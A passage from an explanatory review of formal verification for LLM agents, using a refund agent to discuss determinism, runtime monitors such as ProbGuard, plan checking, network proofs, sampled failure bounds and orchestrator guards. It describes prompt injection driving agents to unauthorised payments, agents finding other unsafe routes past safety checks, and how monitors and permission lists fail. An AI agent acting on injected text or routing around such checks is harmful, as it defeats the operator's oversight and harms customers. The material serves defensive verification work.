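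- *CoRun* (2026) controls the batch shapes instead and reports 15 to 324 % more throughput than batch-invariant inference.
- *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8 % more latency with its own GPU programs.

The figures are hard to compare because each comes from the developers of a competing method and the baselines differ. But they suggest that the overhead of reproducible replies is falling, and that a shop that needs such replies can probably tolerate it.

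Making a function reproducible does not enumerate its outputs. SHA-256, a standard algorithm for computing checksums, always returns the same checksum for the same file, but nobody can list the files that produce a given checksum. Similarly, running a deterministic model on one context shows only what it does with that context, and there are 10^5000 contexts of 1,000 tokens. Qin and colleagues note that a server that always returns zeros would also satisfy their definition.

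Determinism does help with debugging. An engineer who finds a context in which the agent pays twice can replay it exactly and test whether a change to the prompt removes the fault. To replay a whole run, the engineer also has to record what the tools returned because, as Hydari and Iqbal note, fixing the random seed does not keep a web page or a database row from changing.

A checker also doesn't need outputs to have identical text. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) propose comparing only the properties that later steps use. Two software patches count as equivalent if they agree on, for example, tested behaviour, new dependencies and modified files, even if their code differs. This is sound if later steps use nothing else. An agent that keeps its whole history in the context violates that condition, because the model processes all of that text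 on the next turn.

### Model updates

Findings about a network's behaviour apply only to the version studied. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep the file and verify its checksum. With a hosted model, the provider decides how long a version remains available, and Hydari and Iqbal warn that the provider may also change the software and hardware that run it. They do not measure how often such changes affect an agent's actions.

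*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) compares different models in a demonstration system with three agents, one each for weather, greetings and farewells. One rule says that after control passes to the greeting agent, the next call must be the greeting tool and the one after that must return control to the weather agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three roles, ten runs satisfied every rule. With a small Llama 3.2 model in the greeting and farewell roles, some of another ten runs broke the rules. This shows that the order of tool calls can depend on the model even if the prompts and the orchestrator stay the same. Because the replacement model was much weaker, the result is little evidence of the risk from an ordinary update.

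Model updates affect only results that depend on the network's behaviour. A proof that no payment happens without approval, whichever tool the model names, still holds for next year's model if the orchestrator and the tools are unchanged. A probability estimated from runs of the old model may no longer be accurate. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) accept in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that users of their framework would have to re-estimate all its probabilities from new runs after each update.

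### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Suppose that one email in a million would make the refund agent pay a stranger. If customers wrote at random, a shop that receives a thousand emails a day would make its first such payment after almost three years, on average. But an attacker who finds the right wording can send it every day, so a success rate measured on ordinary customers is weak evidence of security. The attack text can also come from a web page or document that one of the agent's tools retrieves.

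Deterministic inference does not help here and may benefit the attacker, because a text that has worked once will work again whenever the rest of the context is the same.

Non-deterministic choice fits an adversary better than probability does, because the checker looks for the worst option rather than the average one. But the adversary's options must be bounded. Models of cryptographic protocols do this by letting the adversary intercept and forge messages but not break the encryption. For an LLM agent, a programmer can list the tools that return text from outsiders, limit the length of that text, and restrict what the agent can do after reading it, but there is no comparable bound on how the network will respond. Bensalem and colleagues cite attack success rates above 84% on one collection of attacks, the Agent Security Bench, so it would be unwise to assume that the network ignores instructions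 in hostile text. A cautious description therefore lets hostile text trigger any call that the agent's permissions allow.

### Why errors may not multiply

People often argue from per-step reliability that long agent runs must fail. If each step is correct with probability 0.99 and errors are independent, all 100 steps of a run are correct with probability 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. To complete 99% of 100-step runs without a mistake, the agent would need a per-step probability of about 0.9999. A Markov chain with the same chance of error at every step gives the same result.

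Independence means that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at another. Bensalem and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this for LLM agents. Each step depends on context from earlier steps, and the same network makes every decision, so a single weakness can cause many errors. If the refund agent misreads the shop's policy in the third step, it will probably repeat the mistake in the tenth.

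Without independence, a 99% success rate per step leaves the success rate of a 100-step run almost undetermined. The errors could all fall in the same 1% of runs, leaving the other 99% flawless, or every run could contain exactly one error, with the errors spread evenly across the steps. Bensalem and colleagues add up the probabilities of failure and subtract the sum from 1, which gives a lower bound on the probability of success under any dependence. This bound is 97% for their three layers of safety checks at 99% each, but 0% for 100 steps at the same rate.

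The chance of a flawless run can be calculated without assuming that errors are independent. By the chain rule of probability, it is the chance that the first step is correct, times the chance that the second is correct given that the first was, and so on. If each of these conditional chances is 0.99, a 100-step run has a 37% chance of being flawless, however the errors are related. But a benchmark that scores steps in isolation does not measure these conditional chances, and they may change as the context grows.

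Agents can also notice and correct their mistakes. If the refund agent corrects nine out of ten errors before they do harm, the chance of a lasting error falls to 0.001 per step. If errors at different steps are independent, about 90% of runs then finish without a lasting error.

Data from Bjarnason and colleagues show how wrong an independence assumption can be, although the data concern repeated runs rather than steps within a run. DeepSWE-preview with the second orchestrator solved 34.4 % of tasks per attempt. If every attempt at every task succeeded independently with this probability, the chance of solving a task in all five attempts would be 0.344^5, or about 0.5 %. The measured figure was 15.5 %. Most likely, the 34.4 % is an average over some tasks that are easy for the model and others that are nearly impossible.

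When errors cluster, assuming they are independent makes a chain of steps that must all succeed look less reliable than it is, and makes backup checks look more reliable than they are. For example, two reviewers that each miss 1% of bad refunds would both miss one in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but may both miss one in 100 if they are the same language model with the same blind spot.

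## Where a language model's decisions have been checked directly

Several research groups have checked a language model's own decisions, and some have obtained exact results. Their work is the best evidence against the claim that model checking cannot handle LLM agents. But each group first restricted the agent or the question, usually so that the text the language model reads could take only a few forms or was left out of the description being checked.

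### Querying the model in every state

In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) check language models that act in small simulated worlds. Each world is a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the actions available in each state and gives the probabilities of the next states for each action. A policy determines which action the agent takes, and a memoryless policy always takes the same action in the same state, whatever happened before. Under such a policy, only the environment's transitions are random, so the MDP and the policy together form a Markov chain.

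Their tool builds this chain step by step:

1. An encoder turns the current state into a prompt that describes the task and the state and requests an action.
2. The language model answers, with a fixed random seed so that the same prompt always gets the same answer.
3. A parser extracts the action from the answer, or falls back on a default if it finds none.
4. The tool adds every state to which that action can lead, with its probability, and repeats the procedure for each new state.
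5. When no new states appear, the model checker Storm analyses the finished chain.

The properties are written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can put limits on probabilities. For example, P≤0.1(F water) means that the probability of ever falling into the water is at most 0.1. Storm can also compute the probability itself. Each state's probability of ever falling into the water is the weighted average of its successors' probabilities, which gives one linear equation per state.

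The first world, Frozen Lake, is a four-by-four version of the icy grid that Akintunde and colleagues used. The agent has to get from cell 0 in the top left corner to cell 15 in the bottom right, past holes at cells 5, 7, 11 and 12. It moves in the chosen direction a third of the time, and otherwise slides to one side or the other, at right angles to that direction. Cell 4 is at the left edge, with a hole to its right. If the agent always chooses "down" there, each move takes it to cell 8, drops it into the hole or leaves it in place against the edge, each with probability 1/3. The probability x that it falls into the hole rather than reaching cell 8 satisfies x = 1/3 + x/3, so x = 1/2. If it chooses "left", it can only stay put or slide up or down, so it cannot fall into a hole from cell 4.

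In the second world, Taxi, a car must reach a petrol station before it runs out of fuel. In the third, Stock Market, a trader buys, sells or holds shares and must not lose all its money and stocks. Gross and colleagues compared five small open-weight models with a policy trained by trial and error in the same world (reinforcement learning). The table gives the probabilities Storm computed.

| Policy | Taxi: runs out of fuel | Frozen Lake: falls into water | Stock Market: goes bankrupt |
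|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

The chains were tiny. They had at most 17 states in Frozen Lake and 6 or 11 in Taxi, and the largest, for Llama in Stock Market, had 691. The Taxi chains had as many transitions as states, so each state had exactly one successor and the checker followed a single path.

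Mistral's zero in Frozen Lake, apparently the best result, is doubtful evidence of skill because the agent could never have reached the goal. Its chain had only four states, while the shortest route to the goal passes through seven cells. An agent that always chooses "up" would produce a chain of exactly this size, with four states and ten transitions, because it would slide back and forth along the top row forever, safe but never reaching the goal. DeepSeek's zero in Taxi is also doubtful evidence of skill, since the parser could not use two of its answers and the default action may have helped.

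Gross and colleagues showed that the method works and that almost all of the time it takes is spent running the language model. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake. The results do not show that language models are bad at such tasks in general, because they come from five models small enough to run on a laptop processor, with prompts that Gross and colleagues did not try to optimise.

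### What the small worlds leave out

LLM agents are hard to check mainly because of the number of possible contexts. Here that number equals the number of states. The prompt is a fixed text with a few numbers filled in, such as the agent's position or the taxi's remaining fuel. The agent receives no other messages and keeps no record of earlier moves.

Adding memory would quickly make this check impractical. Suppose the Frozen Lake prompt also listed all earlier positions. Each move can end in up to three cells, so after 20 moves there could be as many as 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, different histories. Checking them all at one query per second would take about 110 years.

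The computed probability also depends on the fixed seed. Suppose a model in cell 4 would choose "left" in 60% of samples and "down" in the rest. With a fixed seed it makes the same choice every time, and the chain omits the other. An agent that draws a fresh sample on each visit follows a different policy, so the computed probability does not apply to it. Gross and colleagues note that they might be able to include both choices if they had the model's token probabilities, but Ollama, the program that ran the models, did not provide these. This approach would be practical for one-word answers, but for a model that reasons first, it would again require adding up the probabilities of a huge number of texts.

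The method also needs an environment with known probabilities. The game's definition specifies how slippery the ice is, but nobody has comparable probabilities for what customers write after an agent refuses a refund.

An engineer could design a real agent to fit these restrictions. The refund shop could give the model a form instead of the email, with five order statuses, four price bands, three ranges of time since delivery and three counts of earlier refunds. The engineer could then query the model on all 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 possible prompts in a few minutes. But the shop could then store the 180 answers in a table, correct the bad ones and stop using the model for this decision. Exhaustive checking is therefore easiest for decisions that least need a language model's ability to read arbitrary text.

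### Markov chains learned from logged runs

If an agent reads arbitrary text, one can estimate a Markov chain from records of what it did. ProbGuard, a monitor for LLM agents originally called Pro2Guard, does this.

It describes each moment of a run by a few predicates, yes-or-no facts taken from the safety rule. Suppose a household robot must not stay out of the kitchen for longer than a set time while the stove is on. The predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. These three predicates give at most eight abstract states, however long the agent's context is.

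ProbGuard then counts how often each abstract state followed each other one in the recorded runs. If n_i is the number of steps that left state i, and n_ij the number of these that went to state j, the obvious estimate of the transition probability is n_ij/n_i. This gives zero for every transition that the runs happened not to contain, so ProbGuard can use Laplace smoothing, which adds one to the count of each transition that is physically possible:

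(n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

Here k_i is the number of possible successors of state i. For instance, if 30 steps from a state led to its three possible successors 24, 6 and 0 times, the smoothed estimates are 25/33 ≈ 0.76, 7/33 ≈ 0.21 and 1/33 ≈ 0.03. A developer specifies which transitions are possible.

While the agent works, ProbGuard finds the agent's current abstract state and uses the model checker PRISM to compute the probability that the rest of the run will be safe. If the probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the run or adds a warning to the prompt. The warning includes the rule at risk, the current state and the computed probability.

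The household experiment tested an agent based on GPT-4o-mini on SafeAgentBench, a set of simulated household tasks. Without a monitor, 40.63% of runs were unsafe and 59.38% completed the task. When the monitor warned the agent, using a threshold of 0.9, 14.07% of runs were unsafe and 47.74% completed the task. At least 38% of runs therefore ended with neither an unsafe act nor a finished task. When the monitor stopped runs instead of warning the agent, 2.60% were unsafe, but only 10.42% completed the task.

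These are large improvements in safety for a monitor that has almost no information about the agent's text. Some of the benefit may come from the warnings reminding the agent of the rule, rather than from how good the predictions are.

ProbGuard was also tested on Apollo, an autonomous driving system, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a traffic violation or a collision. At a threshold of 0.3, warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, with no false alarms on a separate set of safe drives. Higher thresholds gave warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but the false-alarm rate rose to 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. Apollo combines neural networks with hand-written control code and contains no language model, so these results are evidence for the method but do not show that it can predict an LLM agent's behavior this far ahead.

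### What the statistical guarantee covers

ProbGuard comes with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) theorem. Let P be the true probability that a run stays safe, and P' the probability computed from the learned chain. With enough training runs, the chance that P' differs from P by more than ε is at most δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the calculated number of runs needed in the household tasks ranged from 530 to about 100,000.

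The range is so wide because small errors in single transitions can add up to a large error in the final probability. A conditioning number measures how much these errors can grow, and the required number of runs increases with its square. The conditioning number was between 1 and 481 for the household chains, but between 10^7 and 10^8 for driving, where a car stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of time steps. For driving, the developers therefore dropped the smoothing and settled for a weaker guarantee about the one property that the monitor checks. That guarantee takes 185 to 1,016 runs.

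Both experiments used 30 training runs per task or scenario, too few for the guarantee to apply to any of the reported results. ProbGuard states this and presents the experiments as a test of whether the monitor is useful with little data. Even with enough runs, ε = 0.1 is a coarse guarantee, because a computed safety of 99% would be compatible with a true safety of 89%.

The theorem also assumes that the next abstract state depends only on the current one. But the learned chain averages over different contexts that share an abstract state, so a robot that has left the stove on while it fetches a pan gets the same probability of danger as one that has forgotten about the stove. More runs make the average more precise but don't separate the two cases.

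The guarantee also does not carry over to a new model or to different inputs. By default, ProbGuard collects its runs with uniformly distributed inputs, but an attacker would not choose inputs uniformly. The monitor's warnings also change the process, because they enter the context and the training runs did not contain them.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a layer that tries to keep up with such changes by learning while the agent runs. The layer records each transition between states chosen by the developer, updates an MDP and regularly passes it to Storm. The paper's example is RepairAgent, a program that fixes software bugs, with states such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". One could then compute the expected number of steps to completion, and stop an agent that seems to be repeating the same steps.

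Continuous learning only partly solves the problem of a changing agent. Suppose the monitor has counted 10 bad transitions in 1,000, and an update to the agent then raises the true rate from 1% to 10%. After another 100 transitions, 10 of them bad, the pooled estimate is 20/1,100, or 1.8%. Koohestani points to learning methods for changing environments, which could give more weight to recent observations. But these methods still need some observations of the updated agent, and the first of those may already be harmful.

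Koohestani proposes to predict whether RepairAgent will succeed by computing the maximum probability of success in the MDP. This is the probability under the best possible choice of actions, so it can be higher than the agent's own chance of success. If collecting information first leads to a fix in 60% of cases and guessing does so in 10%, the maximum is 60%, even if the agent always guesses. Predicting how often this agent will succeed requires a Markov chain that includes its actual choices. *AgentGuard* is a proof of concept and reports no measurements of how well its predictions match later runs.

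### Checking one written plan

Many agents write a plan before they act, and the plan is much easier to check than the model that wrote it. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) use a language model to translate such plans into the input language of the model checker NuSMV.

The translation turns each fact into a Boolean variable and gives it an initial value. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it takes effect, and effects, which change the variables. Another variable, "stage", tracks the current step of the plan so that the actions happen in order. The goal becomes the LTL formula F(goal).

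The refund agent might plan to look up the order, obtain an approval and pay. The action "pay" has the precondition "approved" and the effect "paid", and the goal is F(paid). If the plan leaves out the approval, the precondition of "pay" fails, so "paid" never becomes true and NuSMV reports that the plan does not reach its goal.

Ramani and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of PlanBench, a benchmark in which the task is to decide whether a plan is valid. They also had the same models judge the plans directly, without a model checker.

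| Model and method | Unusable output | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, translation and NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% | 99.44% | 93.34% | 96.30% |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65% | 99.65% | 99.65% |
| GPT-4o, translation and NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% | 59.19% | 45.54% | 51.48% |
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 0% | 80.37% | 97.00% | 67.99% | 79.95% |

Precision is the share of accepted plans that are valid, recall is the share of valid plans that the method accepts, and F1 is their harmonic mean. For both models, the direct judgement was more accurate. The scores exclude translations that NuSMV could not process. Counting these as errors lowers GPT-5's accuracy with NuSMV from 95.89% to about 89%.

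On this benchmark, adding a model checker made the verdicts worse. Almost all of GPT-5's loss was in recall, meaning the method rejected valid plans but seldom accepted invalid ones. When actions are dangerous, wrongly rejecting a plan is safer than wrongly accepting one. The translation also produces a formal model that a person can inspect, which a language model's direct judgement does not. Inspection is necessary because Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's formal models passed the check without fully matching the plan.

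NuSMV's check is exact, but it applies to the plan as translated. The agent may depart from its plan as soon as a tool returns something unexpected, and then write a new one. An orchestrator could make the check binding by forcing the agent to execute only the approved steps in the approved order, but then the agent could not react to what it finds.

### Proofs about the network itself

Researchers can also try to prove properties of a neural network's arithmetic. Unlike queries or logged runs, such a proof covers infinitely many inputs at once. A typical property has the form "for every input in this region, the output satisfies this condition". For an image classifier, the region might contain all images in which no pixel differs by more than 1% from a given photograph of a stop sign, and the condition might be that the classifier still recognises the sign.

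The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, because each has one case for positive inputs and another for negative ones. Once the case for every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear and easy to analyse, but n ReLUs have up to 2^n combinations of cases. *Reluplex* (2017) proves the NP-completeness result mentioned earlier.

The same work introduced an algorithm that often avoids the worst case. It first ignores the ReLU constraints and solves only the linear part of the problem, then uses the solutions to derive limits on the units' inputs. For example, if a unit's input must lie between 0.2 and 1.4, the unit is always in its positive case, so the algorithm doesn't need to consider both cases. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that this was enough to verify properties of the ACAS Xu system, a family of 45 networks that issue collision-avoidance advice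 to aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which gives up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations of cases. Earlier methods could handle only networks about a tenth as large.

Verification tools have improved considerably since then. An annual competition compares the leading tools on standard hardware, allowing up to six hours for each set of related problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 25 such sets. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ranked thirteen. The tool α,β-CROWN won both times. It computes upper and lower bounds layer by layer on a graphics processor. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases.

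The 2026 problems still included ACAS Xu. They also included a set named after VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, and a set for vision transformers. Tools can enter a set without solving all of it, so these sets indicate the size of network that developers now attempt to verify, rather than the size they can reliably verify. A language model with ten billion weights is about 70 times larger than VGG-16. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural-network verification as an open problem.

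Even a tool that could process such a model would need a suitable property to check. A small region around one photograph contains the images that a slightly different camera or some dirt on the lens might produce. There is no comparable region for "all emails a customer could send", because two emails that request the same refund may share hardly any words. A proof about all inputs close to one email could be stated, but it would cover a negligible part of what the agent reads. These proofs also usually cover one pass through the network, but a tool call takes a pass for every token.

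Rounding also limits what such proofs establish, because many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds. In the 2026 competition, a counterexample refuted a proof only if it violated the property with no tolerance when the organisers ran the network in a fixed software environment. Counterexamples that fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001 earned points but could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these cases may give different results on another implementation.

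For networks too large for exact analysis, NNV, one of the competing tools, offers a method that gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. Statistical guarantees can also replace proofs for a whole agent.

### Bounding the failure rate with test runs

An engineer can run an agent many times and count failures, without knowing anything about its weights or its states. Suppose that each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. Then n runs are all free of failures with probability (1 − p)^n. If a tester sees no failure, the values of p for which this probability is below 5% are implausible. The limit is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is

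p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the engineer can thus be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. A limit of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs, and one in a million takes about three million.

If some runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the corresponding limits. For example, two failures in 300 runs give an upper limit of about 2.1%, compared with 1% for no failures.

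*How catastrophic is your LLM?* applies this method to conversations in which a user seeks help with a cyberattack or with chemical or biological weapons. Its framework, C3LLM, arranges prompts in a graph, connects those with related meanings, and samples conversations in several ways. The simplest draws prompts independently, another follows connections in the graph, and the most advanced chooses each prompt based on the conversation so far. A second language model classifies each answer as catastrophic or not. For DeepSeek-R1, the lower limit on the failure rate in cybercrime conversations, which allows for sampling uncertainty, exceeded 70% under one of these sampling methods.

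The limits apply only to conversations drawn from that graph in that way, so they do not cover prompts that the graph lacks. Any errors by the model that acts as judge also affect the limits. These problems matter less for a lower limit of 70%, which already shows that the model often fails, than for a low upper limit that someone wants to cite as evidence of safety.

Test runs can also easily fail to be independent. Suppose the refund shop tests 30 emails ten times each and sees no failure. It has 300 runs, but if failures depend on the wording of the email, the repetitions add almost no information. In that case the shop has sampled only 30 emails, so the upper limit on the share of emails that cause a failure is about 9.5% instead of 1%. To get the 1% limit, it needs 300 different emails, drawn at random from those customers send.

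A sampled bound is still the only result discussed here that applies to an unrestricted agent, with its full context, memory and usual random sampling. Its precision depends on the number of runs, not on the size of the state space. But after a model update, the shop has to discard its earlier runs and collect new ones.

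## Replacing the language model with unrestricted choice

Engineers can verify the code around a language model without predicting what the model will do. They describe the system to the checker so that the language model can choose any action its interface offers at any time, and the checker explores every choice. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, calls a language model treated this way an "adversarial non-deterministic oracle".

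This replacement removes the text from the state. The description keeps only what the orchestrator records, such as whether somebody has approved a payment, so it no longer has to represent the 10^5000 possible contexts. In Metere's example, an agent may use ten kinds of action, and an eleventh category covers everything else. This gives 11^8, or about 214 million, possible sequences of eight calls, few enough for a computer to go through them all.

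The result is an over-approximation, a simplified model that allows every behaviour of the real agent and possibly more. It covers the agent's normal behaviour, but also an agent that pays at random, one that looks up the same order forever, and one that follows any instruction in an attacker's email.

### Why the result applies to the real agent

Suppose that every state of the real agent corresponds to one state of the description, which one obtains by discarding the text and keeping the recorded facts. The correspondence has to meet three requirements:

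- Every initial state of the real agent corresponds to an initial state of the description.
- Whenever the real agent can move from one state to another, the description permits a step between the corresponding states.
- Corresponding states have the same labels.

Replacing each state in any run of the real agent with its counterpart gives a sequence that starts in an initial state and takes only permitted steps, so it is a run of the description. It also has the same labels in the same order as the real run. An LTL formula depends only on the labels along a run, so it has the same truth value on both. If the checker has shown that the formula holds on every run of the description, then it holds on the real run, regardless of how the language model made its choices.

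*Skeleton Abstraction for Universal Temporal Properties* (2021) calls such a correspondence a simulation relation and states the result for a larger logic, ACTL*, which can also nest statements about all possible futures. But a run of the description that violates the formula does not by itself show anything about the real system, as Piribauer and Zschuppe point out in *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (2026).

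### The two conditions

In practice, the argument is most likely to fail because some real step has no match. Whether every real step has one depends on two facts about the software.

One condition is that the interface must be the model's only route to the world. Metere's only structural assumption about the agent is that the runtime can intercept every tool call before it takes effect. He says that all orchestrators using the file format he studies satisfy this assumption, but he does not test this claim. A web search that runs on the provider's servers is an exception, and so is a payment password in a file that a general-purpose tool can read. Guardrails and access controls can close such routes, but the proof assumes that they are already closed.

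The other condition is that tools behave as modelled. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a permission language for agents and verifies the language's core with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The guarantees depend on each tool having only its declared effects. Suppose the refund shop's lookup tool also marks an order as "returned", and another system automatically refunds returned orders. The real agent can then trigger a payment with a step that is harmless according to the description.

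This condition is hardest to meet for tools that run code. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show that a list of permitted tools gives little protection if it includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An agent that calls only permitted tools can still pass a dangerous program to the interpreter as data. Franco and Gershenson construct agents of this kind for which no algorithm can decide, for every input, whether the dangerous program will run. Limits on time and memory make the question decidable, but it is then PSPACE-complete and so probably intractable in the worst case.

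Their title is reasonable for an agent with a shell and broad permissions. But their theorems define danger by what a program computes, while the shop wants to know which calls its orchestrator will carry out. A checker can determine that when the tools are few and simple. If the shop adds a shell, the description must let the shell step do anything the account's permissions allow. If the account can reach the payment service, the checker immediately finds a possible unapproved payment.

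Someone also has to check that the description matches the deployed code. *PerMIT* (2026), which protects agents' long-term memory against tampering, proves its theorems for arbitrary agent strategies but states that the proofs do not certify that the deployed orchestrator matches the formal model.

### A refund agent with 36 states

Whether a refund is allowed does not depend only on the call itself. According to *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks the actions of agents that issue refunds and change orders, it can also depend on the database, earlier actions and prior authorisation. The description of the shop's agent therefore records four facts about a case:

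- its position: the model is choosing, a person is considering a request, or the case is closed
- the amount: small (up to £50) or large
- whether the agent holds an approval
- how many refunds it has paid: 0, 1, or 2 or more

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations. The amount comes from the order record, so the model cannot change it. Two groups of amounts are enough because the orchestrator only compares the amount with £50. At the start, the model is choosing, there is no approval and there are no refunds, and the amount may be small or large.

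| Position | Possible steps | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model choosing | look up | none |
| | ask | a person considers the request |
| | pay | one more refund |
| | close | the case is closed |
| Person considering | approve | approval held, model choosing |
| | refuse | model choosing |
| | no answer yet | none |
| Closed | dummy step | none |

Malformed output has the same effect as a lookup. The person may also choose freely. This matters because the model writes the request the person reads, and might write a misleading one.

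**No large refund without earlier approval.** In the first version, the dispatcher (the part of the orchestrator that carries out tool calls) executes every valid call. The checker finds a counterexample in one step by starting with a large amount and trying "pay". The engineer then adds a guard so that the dispatcher pays only if the amount is small or the agent holds an approval.

With the guard, 30 of the 36 combinations are reachable. The other six combine a large amount, no approval and at least one refund with each of the three positions. In this version an approval never lapses, so a violation would have to pass through one of these six. The rule therefore holds whatever the language model outputs.

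**No more large refunds than approvals.** The guarded version still fails this rule. The counterexample is ask, approve, pay, pay: the agent uses one approval twice. This is the weakness of ¬pay W approve, which restricts only what happens before the first approval. A stronger formula for large cases is

G(pay ⇒ X(¬pay W approve)),

where "pay" and "approve" are the names of steps. After each payment, there must be no other until a new approval. Together with the previous rule, this means that payments can never outnumber approvals.

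To fix this, the dispatcher should cancel the approval for a large refund before it calls the payment service. If it waited for confirmation and the service paid but its reply got lost, the agent would still hold the approval and could pay again. Agenra cancels approvals and uses up quotas before the tool runs, so a failed attempt uses them up too. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) uses a growing record of used approvals to prove in Lean that each approval can be used only once, but it does not prove that a real approval service keeps this record correctly.

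Neither rule prevents the agent from paying a small refund twice, since small refunds need no approval. If no case needs more than one refund, the dispatcher can refuse to pay a second one. This would also have prevented the agent from using an approval twice.

**Every case closes** (F closed) is a liveness property. It fails because the model can look up records forever, and also because the person might never answer. Each counterexample ends by repeating one state forever.

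Fairness assumptions could remove both counterexamples, as with the office door. Weak fairness means that a step which stays possible without interruption eventually happens. Strong fairness means that a step which becomes possible again and again eventually happens, even if there are interruptions. If "close" is strongly fair and the person's answer is weakly fair, every case closes.

But nobody can prove that the model eventually chooses "close", because that is a claim about the neural network. Agents are known to repeat the same failed search. A fairness assumption is justified only if something in the system guarantees it, such as a clock that triggers a timeout.

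The engineer therefore gives the model 20 turns, after which the dispatcher closes the case and hands it to staff. If a person has not answered after 48 hours, the orchestrator treats this as a refusal. The state also includes the number of turns left, from 0 to 20, so there are 36 × 21 = 756 combinations. Each choice uses a turn, so the model cannot keep choosing forever, and weak fairness for the timeout is enough to end every wait. The checker now returns "yes", although a model that asks for approval on all 20 turns could keep a case open for 40 days.

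The real model can also fail to answer, for example if the provider's server is down, and a tool can fail to return. In the formal model used by Franco and Gershenson, an agent that requests a program which never stops is stuck forever. This doesn't affect safety properties, because nothing bad happens while the agent waits. But the property "every case closes" also requires timeouts on the network call and on every tool.

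The checker cannot verify whether the customer deserved the refund, because none of the 36 combinations records this and the orchestrator could not compute it. An approval does not prove that the refund was deserved either. Agenra, for instance, checks that an approval exists and cancels it after use, but does not check the reviewer's judgement.

### False alarms and refinement

An engineer might reduce the description to 18 combinations by dropping the amount. Each pair of states that differed only in the amount then becomes a single state with the steps of both. Piribauer and Zschuppe allow such merging only for states with the same labels, and here the label "large" differs. The engineer therefore has to treat every case as possibly large.

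Now the rule about approval appears to fail even with the guard. The guard allows small refunds without approval, so the merged state has an unapproved payment step. The checker reports this step as a violation because the refund might be large. This is a false alarm, since the real dispatcher takes the step only when the amount is small. Restoring the amount splits the merged state and removes the false alarm.

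This is abstraction refinement. The technique makes no progress on the network itself, but it works here because the missing detail is a variable in the guard's code.

Other alarms arise because the checker lets the language model choose freely, and adding detail about the orchestrator does not remove them. Suppose the shop wants the agent never to ask for approval of a small refund, and the checker reports that it could ask. The real model might never do so, but that would depend only on the network's behaviour. The engineer can instead change the program so that the dispatcher rejects such requests.

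### What does not carry over

A proof that nothing bad happens in the description also applies to the real agent, but a proof that something good is possible does not. Piribauer and Zschuppe illustrate this with a number x that goes up or down by 1 at every step. A coarse description allows x to be 0 after three steps, but a finer one rules this out. For the refund agent, the description contains a run in which the agent looks up the order, gets an approval, pays the refund and closes the case. The real model may never produce this run, perhaps because it doesn't request approval when it should.

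Guards can even make it harder to finish a task. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that handle customer transactions. The safety checks stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than one task in twenty without a mistake or a violation, because they found other unsafe routes. This is one study, and the figures could be very different elsewhere. The shop's two payment rules also don't require the task to be finished, since a dispatcher that refused every payment would satisfy both.

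Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues show that broadening a permission can block a task. Suppose an agent has to delete files A and B once each. It has a single-use permission to delete B, followed by one to delete A, and the monitor always uses the first that fits. Somebody then extends the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the extended permission and can no longer delete B. To detect such problems, the researchers look for a simulation between the old permissions and the new ones. On 51 changes that they wrote themselves, their checks certified all 21 that kept every workflow possible and none of the other 30. A certificate shows that the agent is still allowed to take its old route, but doesn't predict whether it will do so.

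Replacing the language model with unrestricted choice also means we cannot calculate the probability of a failure, because unrestricted choice assigns no probabilities to the options. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) proves that a certain type of robot controller can be modelled as a Markov chain, but the theorem assumes a probability distribution over everything the environment might do in response.

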